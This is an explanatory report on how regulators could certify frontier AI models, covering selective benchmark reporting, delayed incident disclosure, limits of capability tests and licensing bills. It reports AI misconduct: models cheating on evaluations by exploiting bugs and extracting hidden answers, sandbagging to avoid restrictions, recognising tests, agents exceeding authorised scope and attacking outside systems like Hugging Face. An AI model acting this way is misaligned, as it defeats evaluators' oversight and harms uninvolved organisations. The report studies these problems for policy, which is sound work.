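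Readers may also form different impressions from different documents. OpenAI writes in the launch announcement that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary, describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Only the full card includes AISI's finding that Astra went out of scope in 12% of runs. The tests were different, so both figures can be correct, but OpenAI put the better one where more people would see it. However, it acknowledges in all three documents that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

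The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares many more developers. A Stanford-led team scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, so the fall in the average does not measure how much less any one developer disclosed. Companies were least open about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have after release. The index rewards disclosure, so a company can gain points for a statement that nobody has verified.

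### One model with two scores

On the day Astra launched, readers could find two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between moves.

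ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, this harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
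|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still scored 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

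OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It added in a footnote that it used its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world use and does not specifically target this benchmark. OpenAI did not give the 62.7% figure. ARC Prize published both figures and called the Standard harness the consistent way to compare developers. It described Astra's results as a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can.

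OpenAI had made a reasonable case for its harness before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, so the higher score may better reflect what its customers get.

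This explains Astra's 99.9%, but not why OpenAI's launch table compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the two models are 55 points apart. The other 37 points of the 92-point gap come from changing Astra's harness. OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered, because it had measured their effect on Sol five weeks earlier. It may have had no Provider Adapter score for Sol on the non-public games, but it could have also shown Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. The mismatched comparison spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat.

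A certifier should use the 62.7% score to compare developers under equal conditions, and the 99.9% score to learn how much a model can do with good support. A developer that wanted a low score, as it might in a test for dangerous capabilities, could truthfully report 17.5% for the same model and games.

Developers had more room to select results on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined how the site worked up to April 2025 and found that a small group of developers could test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, according to the paper.

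The site calculated its ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. The method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and choosing the best of several private tries breaks that assumption. In the researchers' simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, so luck and selection could make two equal models look clearly different. The researchers also submitted several versions to the real site and found gains even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

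The site's operators replied in 2025 that any developer could submit more models for testing. They also argued that it made little sense to publish scores for unreleased models, because other people could not test them. Equal access would make the contest fairer to developers, but readers would still not know how many versions each had tried. ARC Prize is more open about the choice of harness, since it now plans to publish clearly labelled results from both harnesses.

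### Delay as a form of selection

A developer can also choose when to disclose. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

OpenAI did not know about the access from June until August, which suggests a weakness in its monitoring. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Only this second part of the delay could involve strategic withholding.

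OpenAI launched Astra during that second period. It discussed the attack on Hugging Face in the Astra card, but not the access to the Australian portal. The portal incident may have involved a different model, and the timing alone is no evidence that OpenAI delayed because of the launch. Still, a certifier deciding on September 3 whether to trust OpenAI's controls would have lacked a relevant fact that OpenAI already knew.

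Such gaps add up if incidents are frequent. Suppose a developer discovers one incident a month and reports each one 40 days later. On an average day, it knows about 1.3 incidents that the certifier has not heard of. If it reports within three days, that number falls to 0.1. With the 40-day delay, the certifier can infer little from a month without reports.

### Telling caution from concealment

Developers have good reasons to keep some things from the public. Criminals could use a published software flaw before the maintainer fixes it, and competitors could copy published training methods. An incident report written in the first few days may be wrong, and attackers could learn from it what the investigators know.

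These reasons apply much less to a certifier that keeps information confidential, so the certifier can learn something by asking in private. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the certifier thinks a developer is equally likely to have innocent or strategic reasons for leaving a working attack out of a public card. Almost any developer would leave it out, so the certifier learns almost nothing from the omission. But if 90% of developers with innocent reasons would show the attack to the certifier in confidence, compared with 30% of those with strategic reasons, a refusal raises the probability of a strategic reason from 50% to about 88%. The inference is weaker if honest developers fear leaks or fear that the certifier will pass the information to prosecutors.

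Some reasons for secrecy also expire. OpenAI says it has reported the flaws Astra found in the browser and operating system to the maintainers. Once the flaws are fixed and users have updated their software, naming the products will be much less dangerous. If OpenAI then publishes the details, its reason for withholding them will look more credible. Trade secrets can stay valuable for years, so waiting for later publication is a less useful way to check claims about them.

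A certifier could also compare the results a developer withholds with those it publishes. A developer concerned about hazardous detail should withhold equally dangerous results whether they are flattering or embarrassing, while one withholding strategically should hold back mainly the results that hurt its case. To make this comparison, the certifier needs a list of planned tests made before the results were known, like the register of drug trials. It also needs to know whether outside testers may publish their findings without the developer's approval.

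The most useful evidence about incidents would be dated internal records of when staff first knew, who they told and why they waited. If a developer takes about as long to report incidents shortly before a launch as at other times, the delays probably reflect the time needed to investigate. If it takes longer before launches to report incidents that are equally hard to investigate, strategic delay becomes more likely. The Australian case is a single incident and cannot show such a pattern, but a certifier that collected these records from every developer could look for one.

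## How well tests reveal what a frontier model can do

Whether a test is worth running depends on its cost and its detection rate. In the running example, a certifier that starts from a belief of 0.7 should pay 0.15 for a test only if the test exposes at least 54% of dangerous products. If the test costs 0.30, it has to expose at least 67%. Nobody has measured the cost and detection rate of tests for frontier AI models, but evaluators' published work gives some idea of both.

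### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR could not settle on a figure for Sol because the model often cheated and the result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

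| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

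None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill the task was not meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If a certifier required extra safeguards above a hypothetical limit of 40 hours, Sol would need them under every method except METR's usual one.

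METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR therefore relied partly on the applicant's disclosures when its own test failed to give a clear answer.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

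### Too few long tasks

A test can't put an upper limit on a model's ability unless it includes tasks that the model fails. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR has few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

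The choice of tasks also affects the results. With the January changes, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR attributed such shifts mostly to the new tasks and random noise, but the software that runs the tests also mattered. Two of five models did significantly better with METR's old software than with the new.

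Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR hires skilled professionals to attempt them. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, paying three people to attempt a 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and 50 such tasks would cost $900,000. Running the models also costs money. In a separate experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, METR let each AI agent spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two of the six models seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed their gains were noise.

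A time horizon is also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A certifier that set its limits in hours would need to allow for this.

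METR released a new version of its measure in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Staff have to judge such work themselves, so the new tasks probably make testing more expensive. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

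Some critics think METR's results make models look more capable than they are. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. METR accepts part of this criticism. It found that models do substantially worse when people judge the models' work as a whole than when the work is scored automatically.

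If the critics are right, a certifier using such tests would raise more false alarms but not necessarily miss fewer dangerous models. The objection is also weaker for some kinds of misuse. A model that fails half the time may not be worth using as a research assistant, but an attacker who can easily retry may need it to succeed only once.

### Cost and delay

METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model. In theory this takes about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to review suspicious runs, so it usually takes at least one to two weeks. That would fit into a 30-day review, but METR does not have the capacity to test every model. After an update in May 2026, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models that had no time-horizon estimate.

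Some questions take much longer to answer. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 participants in mid-2025 to find out whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, and published it in February 2026. On the main outcome, four participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

This is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices much more capable, but a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result. A certifier would need many more participants to detect such an effect reliably.

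A certifier with 30 days could not recruit the participants, run the laboratory work and analyse the results. By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had also released newer models, and the trial could not settle what those could do. It can still help a certifier interpret a new model's score on written biology tests, if the certifier knows how an older model did both on those tests and in the trial. This comparison becomes less reliable the more the two models' abilities differ.

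The US government's testing centre has little money for work on this scale. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its UK counterpart, AISI, gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, puts AISI's funding at almost six times the US centre's and its staff at more than three times. The two funding ratios imply a UK budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million.

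At $10,000 per run, the US centre's entire budget would pay for 1,000 runs, about as many as METR makes for one model. Short tasks cost far less, so the centre could run more of those, but it could not afford many long ones. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor thinks it will need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More money might not be enough, because the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies.

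Outsiders also now learn less from the centre's tests. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline that month, but the findings had little influence on the decision.

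The centre would also have to work out what to measure. The Associated Press reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Evaluators used to check only whether it had booked the right flight, but it may have made a serious mistake while booking it. Evaluators have to examine every step to notice such mistakes, which makes a test more expensive but also more likely to expose a problem.

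### Models that underperform on purpose

So far we have assumed that the model tries to do well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could recognise models that were hiding their abilities, or sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers.

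These evaluators had far more access than an outside tester usually gets. They had the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the full record of each test, and they could change any instruction. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the records, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

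| | First phase | Second phase, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The evaluators did worse than chance in both phases. After the first phase, they thought only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was fit to deploy. They were also very suspicious of an honest model that was effectively a copy of the weak model they had been given as a trusted reference. They had expected it to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

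| Check | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| Reading test records | Found nothing suspicious about Cedar and cast doubt on honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Often raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
| Looking for deception in internal activity | Pointed correctly to Cedar, but odd speech habits set off false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer to the same test | Brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models' scores |
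| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed widely, but not on Oak, which did so only on hacking tasks |

Training on the same test was the most successful method. It exposed Cedar in the second phase, and a later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 35 percentage points. The evaluators missed Oak because they ran out of time to try the method on it, so the detection rate depended partly on staff hours.

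A certifier may not need to know whether a model is sandbagging. Training every model on an example of the task before scoring it gives a better measure of what the model can do, whether its original score was low because of sandbagging or poor elicitation. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training. The developer must let the certifier train the model, however, and for a dangerous capability, somebody has to produce and protect a correct example of a dangerous task.

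Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate a detection rate. One catch out of two is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 99%. They also point out that a model which developed this behaviour by itself could be easier to catch than theirs, for instance if its written reasoning revealed the behaviour, or harder to catch if it resisted elicitation. Their set-up most resembles a case in which a developer deliberately prepares a model to deceive the certifier.

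### Detecting underperformance from scores alone

A certifier without access to a model's weights might look for suspicious patterns in its scores. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, developed a statistical test for such patterns and tried it on simulated agents. Each agent faces 50 tasks and scores more points for more dangerous answers. The evaluators withhold the agent from use if its total reaches a limit, and otherwise let it act without supervision afterwards.

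The test compares how likely a strategic agent would be to produce a given series of scores with how likely a truly incapable agent would be to produce it. If the incapable agent is much more likely to do so, the certifier accepts that the tested agent is harmless.

With a lenient limit of 500 points, the test could distinguish strategic agents from incapable ones almost perfectly, because a strategic agent showed some of its ability before holding back. With a limit of 100 points, which leaves room for only one extremely dangerous answer, the test became almost useless once the agent could expect even 100 steps of freedom afterwards, because a strategic agent then behaved almost exactly like an incapable one.

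A certifier that fears a catastrophe will want a strict limit, but in this model a stricter limit makes deception harder to detect. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the limit is. This is difficult if the certifier publishes its standard, as the earlier section on commitment recommended. As a compromise, the certifier could publish the level of risk it accepts but keep the test items and scoring rules secret.

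These results all come from simulations in which the researchers knew how each kind of agent behaved. A certifier would have to guess how a real model behaves, and Dyer and colleagues accept that an advanced agent might anticipate their test.

### When a high score costs permissions

Another approach is to give the model no reason to underperform. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a rule that sets a model's permissions, such as a spending limit, based on its test scores. It assumes that a model can hide abilities but cannot fake them, so it can score below its true ability but not above it.

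For example, suppose each task calls for spending between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely. The model can identify the right amount but is always biased toward spending more. The user's loss is the square of the error. The model is equally likely to be weak or strong, and a weak model cannot handle payments above $80.

| | Weak model overspends by $10, strong by $40 | Weak model overspends by $40, strong by $10 |
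|---|---|---|
| Best limit for the weak model, if its type is known | $80 | $60 |
| Best limit for the strong model, if its type is known | $60 | $90 |
| Does the strong model gain by scoring low? | Yes | No |
| Best workable rule | About $71 for both | $60 for a low score, $90 for a high one |

In the first case, the strong model would score low to get the higher limit. The best the user can do is give both models the same limit, so testing adds nothing. In the second case, the strong model gains nothing by scoring low, and the weak one cannot imitate it. With the test, the user then does as well as if they already knew which model was which.

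Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, a rule avoids sandbagging only if a higher score never leads to tighter limits. If more capable models are better aligned with the user, such a rule can achieve everything that full knowledge would. If they are worse aligned, testing is no better than setting a single limit for all models.

The safety policies that Bergemann and colleagues quote from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. These policies make sense if the test scores are accurate, but they give a strategic model a reason to score low. A developer that wants to launch quickly has a similar incentive to put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. The argument applies to the model itself only if the model understands how its score affects its permissions and cares about the result.

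### Models that recognise tests

Models seem to meet at least part of that condition. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which frontier models distinguished records of tests from those of ordinary use at rates well above chance. They also summarise Anthropic's 2026 findings that Claude Opus 5 can tell tests from real use when asked, though it rarely mentions this in more realistic tests. A version saved during the training of a model related to Claude Mythos 5 had become more aware of what was grading it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment METR was testing it in.

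A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. Volkswagen's software had to recognise the emissions test and also change how the car ran. The evidence that AI models change their behaviour when they recognise a test comes mainly from contrived scenarios. In work that Bergemann and colleagues cite, models deliberately did worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of their knowledge.

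METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had detected and reported cases of cheating and concealment, so METR thought the company would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who saw only the drop in misbehaviour could not tell whether the model had really improved or had learned to hide it. METR says testing before release cannot settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

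### Tests that reach real systems

A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's separate investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, and that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

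The expected damage from a test is part of its cost. In the running example, suppose one test in 100 does 4 units of harm, as much as approving a dangerous product. That raises the cost of a test from 0.15 to 0.19. The certifier should then test only when its belief is between about 0.60 and 0.94, instead of between 0.575 and 0.95. A certifier that ignores harm to outsiders will test more often than it should.

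Evaluators can reduce this risk by cutting off internet access and simulating the targets. AISI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra. No real system was at risk, but Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. Safer tests may therefore be easier for a model to recognise, and if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, they will detect misbehaviour less often.

### Effects on cost and detection rate

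| Finding | Cost of testing | Detection rate | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's result for Sol depends on how it scores cheating | Rises, because people must review suspicious runs | Uncertain, and lower if the chosen method understates the model | Real model, constructed tasks |
| METR has few long tasks | Rises, because new ones are expensive | Falls for the most capable models | Real models, constructed tasks |
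| The biology trial took months and had few successes | Rises sharply | Low for moderate effects | Real laboratory work, older AI models |
| Evaluators often misjudged sandbagging models | Rises with staff time and access | Low without training, and higher with it | Models prepared for the experiment |
| Strict limits make strategic scores look honest | Little change | Falls as limits get stricter | Simulation |
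| Rules that punish high scores encourage sandbagging | No direct effect | Falls if models or developers respond | Theory |
| Models recognise tests | Rises, because realistic tests are harder to build | Falls if models also behave differently | Tests of real models, some in contrived scenarios |
| Evaluations reached real systems | Rises by the expected damage | May fall if evaluators make tests less realistic | Real incidents |

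The evidence on cost comes mostly from evaluators' actual work, while the evidence on deliberate underperformance comes mostly from artificial set-ups. None of these evaluators reports a frontier model that passed an official review by hiding a dangerous capability. They might not know if one had, because it would have looked to them like a harmless model.

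## Licensing frontier AI: the rules, the proposals and the objections

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get government approval before it releases a frontier AI model. Existing rules mostly make developers publish documents and report incidents. Several American bills would go further, and they differ most in who examines the model and what happens if the examination isn't finished.

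### The schemes and where they stand

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a lasting system for reviewing models before release.

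The American AI Security Act would make such reviews compulsory. The news site MeriTalk reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, 2026. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete its review and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

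The main safety bill in the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license assessors instead of models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment by a federally licensed private body. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

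Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they evaluate. A federal judge could suspend a model at the department's request, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

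California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish risk frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill, SB 315, by early June 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the main difference from the California and New York laws is that the Illinois bill requires independent audits.

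The EU AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. However, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the most capable models itself and tell a developer to withdraw a model.

| Scheme | What the developer provides | Who examines it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to a model, if it chooses | NSA and other agencies | Government |
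| American AI Security Act | Access to the model, and information on training, safety tests and release plans | NSA | Presumably the government |
| FRONTIER Act | A public risk framework and evidence for auditors | Private auditors, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | The developer pays its auditor |
| Anthropic's draft | Test results | Registered private evaluators | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
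| California SB 53 | A public risk framework, model reports and incident reports | Mainly the developer | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, evaluations and incident reports | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer, for its own tests |

The same schemes also differ in what happens when evidence is missing or late.

| Scheme | If the developer stays silent | When time runs out | Main sanction |
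|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | It can release the model | It can release the model | None in the order |
| American AI Security Act | It cannot lawfully release the model | It can release the model if the government is late | No release until it follows the NSA's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | It breaks the law, but needs no licence to release | No release deadline | Civil or criminal penalties, and suspension for imminent risk |
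| Anthropic's draft | Release continues unless a judge stops it | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing | Suspension by a court |
| California SB 53 | It breaks the law, but needs no licence to release | No release deadline | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | It breaks the law, and the Commission can demand the information | No release deadline | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

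In most of these schemes, a developer that stays silent risks a fine but can still release its model. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large, so a developer could easily find it cheaper to pay than to disclose. A much stricter US Senate bill, S. 2938, would prohibit deployment by any developer that failed to take part in a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day.

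Congress had passed none of these bills by December 1, 2026, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so a version of her bill has better prospects than the others.

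### When the reviewers run out of time

If a model is approved automatically when the review deadline passes, some developers have a reason to slow the review down. In this example, the certifier uses the earlier test, which costs 0.15, detects 75% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The certifier finishes on time in 80% of cases if the developer submits a clear file, but in only 40% if the developer buries the same facts in other material. The table shows the model's chance of approval.

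| | Clear file | Bulky file |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline ends in approval, safe model | 100% | 100% |
| Deadline ends in approval, dangerous model | 40% | 70% |
| Deadline ends in rejection, safe model | 80% | 40% |
| Deadline ends in rejection, dangerous model | 20% | 10% |

If late reviews end in approval, submitting the bulky file raises a developer's chance of approval by 30 percentage points if its model is dangerous, but not if it is safe. With 70% of models safe, the certifier gains an average of 0.07 per application when files are clear. It loses an average of 0.29 if developers with dangerous models submit bulky files, so it would do better to reject every application unreviewed.

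If the certifier rejects any model whose review is late, every developer wants it to finish on time, and developers with safe models want this most. The certifier earns 0.17 when files are clear and 0.01 when they are bulky.

A developer can easily keep a certifier that is short of staff from finishing its review before the deadline. Five reviewers have about 100 working days between them in a 30-day window, and about 200 with the extension in the American AI Security Act. They can finish a file that takes 80 working days to examine, but not one that takes 250, even with the extension. A developer can also use up the reviewers' time without lengthening its file, by applying in the same month as its competitors.

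The certifier has some defences. If preparing a bulky file costs anything, developers with safe models won't bother, so bulk becomes a bad sign. On the last day, the NSA could also recommend against release because it had not finished its review. In the example, its belief would still be 0.7, below the approval bar of 0.8, so it would prefer to refuse. The deadline therefore matters much less if the law accepts an unfinished review as a reason for refusal than if the agency has to show that it found something.

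If late reviews end in rejection, the agency can block a good model by doing nothing, and a budget cut delays every release. If they end in approval instead, a legislature can weaken the law by underfunding the reviewers, and the American testing centre is already short of money.

A law could start the review period only when the file is complete, though the agency could then delay by repeatedly calling files incomplete. It could require a short summary that reviewers can trace to the full test records, with penalties for leaving out bad results. Or, if the agency doesn't finish its review in time, the law could let the developer release the model to a few customers under close monitoring. This last option gives developers a reason to cooperate without making them wait indefinitely for a slow agency.

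Under Anthropic's draft, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the evaluator completes its assessment, so an evaluator can delay reporting unfavorable findings by leaving the assessment open.

### Private assessors

Private assessors could add staff and expertise that governments lack. Two California bills introduced in 2025 address their role. SB 813 would let private bodies certify AI developers and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

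Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, expects auditors to compete on leniency under Anthropic's draft because the draft does not license them. Theory supports this concern only under certain conditions. Suppose a strict auditor detects 75% of dangerous models, a cheaper, lax one detects 25%, and neither fails safe models. If the law treats every pass alike, all developers choose the lax auditor.

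A certifier that can tell the assessors apart can change this. If 70% of models are safe, a pass from the strict assessor raises the certifier's belief that a model is safe to 0.90, while a pass from the lax one raises it only to 0.76. If the certifier requires 0.8 for approval, only the strict assessor's pass is enough, so developers with safe models choose that assessor. Competition between certifiers can improve information, as in the earlier theory, when somebody reads each certificate sceptically. A law that requires only that developers use a registered evaluator, no matter which one, removes that scrutiny.

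Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would review applications from private bodies seeking a licence to verify AI models. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its planned tests and methods. A body would lose its licence if models it had verified exceeded the acceptable level of risk, though it could keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

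This gives assessors a good reason to look for problems, but also a reason to report too many. A warning protects an assessor's licence if something later goes wrong, and the bill's grounds for revocation do not include excessive caution. If developers could choose among assessors, they would push them to report fewer problems. The threat of revocation also does little to discourage laxity about rare disasters, since a lax assessor could verify models for years before any failure was discovered.

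Anthropic's draft forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator the next year. If an evaluator earns $200,000 a year in profit from a client and expects to keep that client for five years, an unfavorable report that raises the risk of losing the client by 40 percentage points costs the evaluator $400,000 in expected profit. The Gujarat trial improved reporting partly because plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

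The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because developers do not fund them and they already have secure facilities. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The research centres would meet his objection about clearances better than the one about capacity, since they would need more staff to assess every leading model.

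### How far the comparison with medicines goes

The case for approval regulation is that courts cannot repair some harms after they happen. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals when he called for binding rules in June. Firms in these industries have to produce evidence of safety before many people are exposed to their products.

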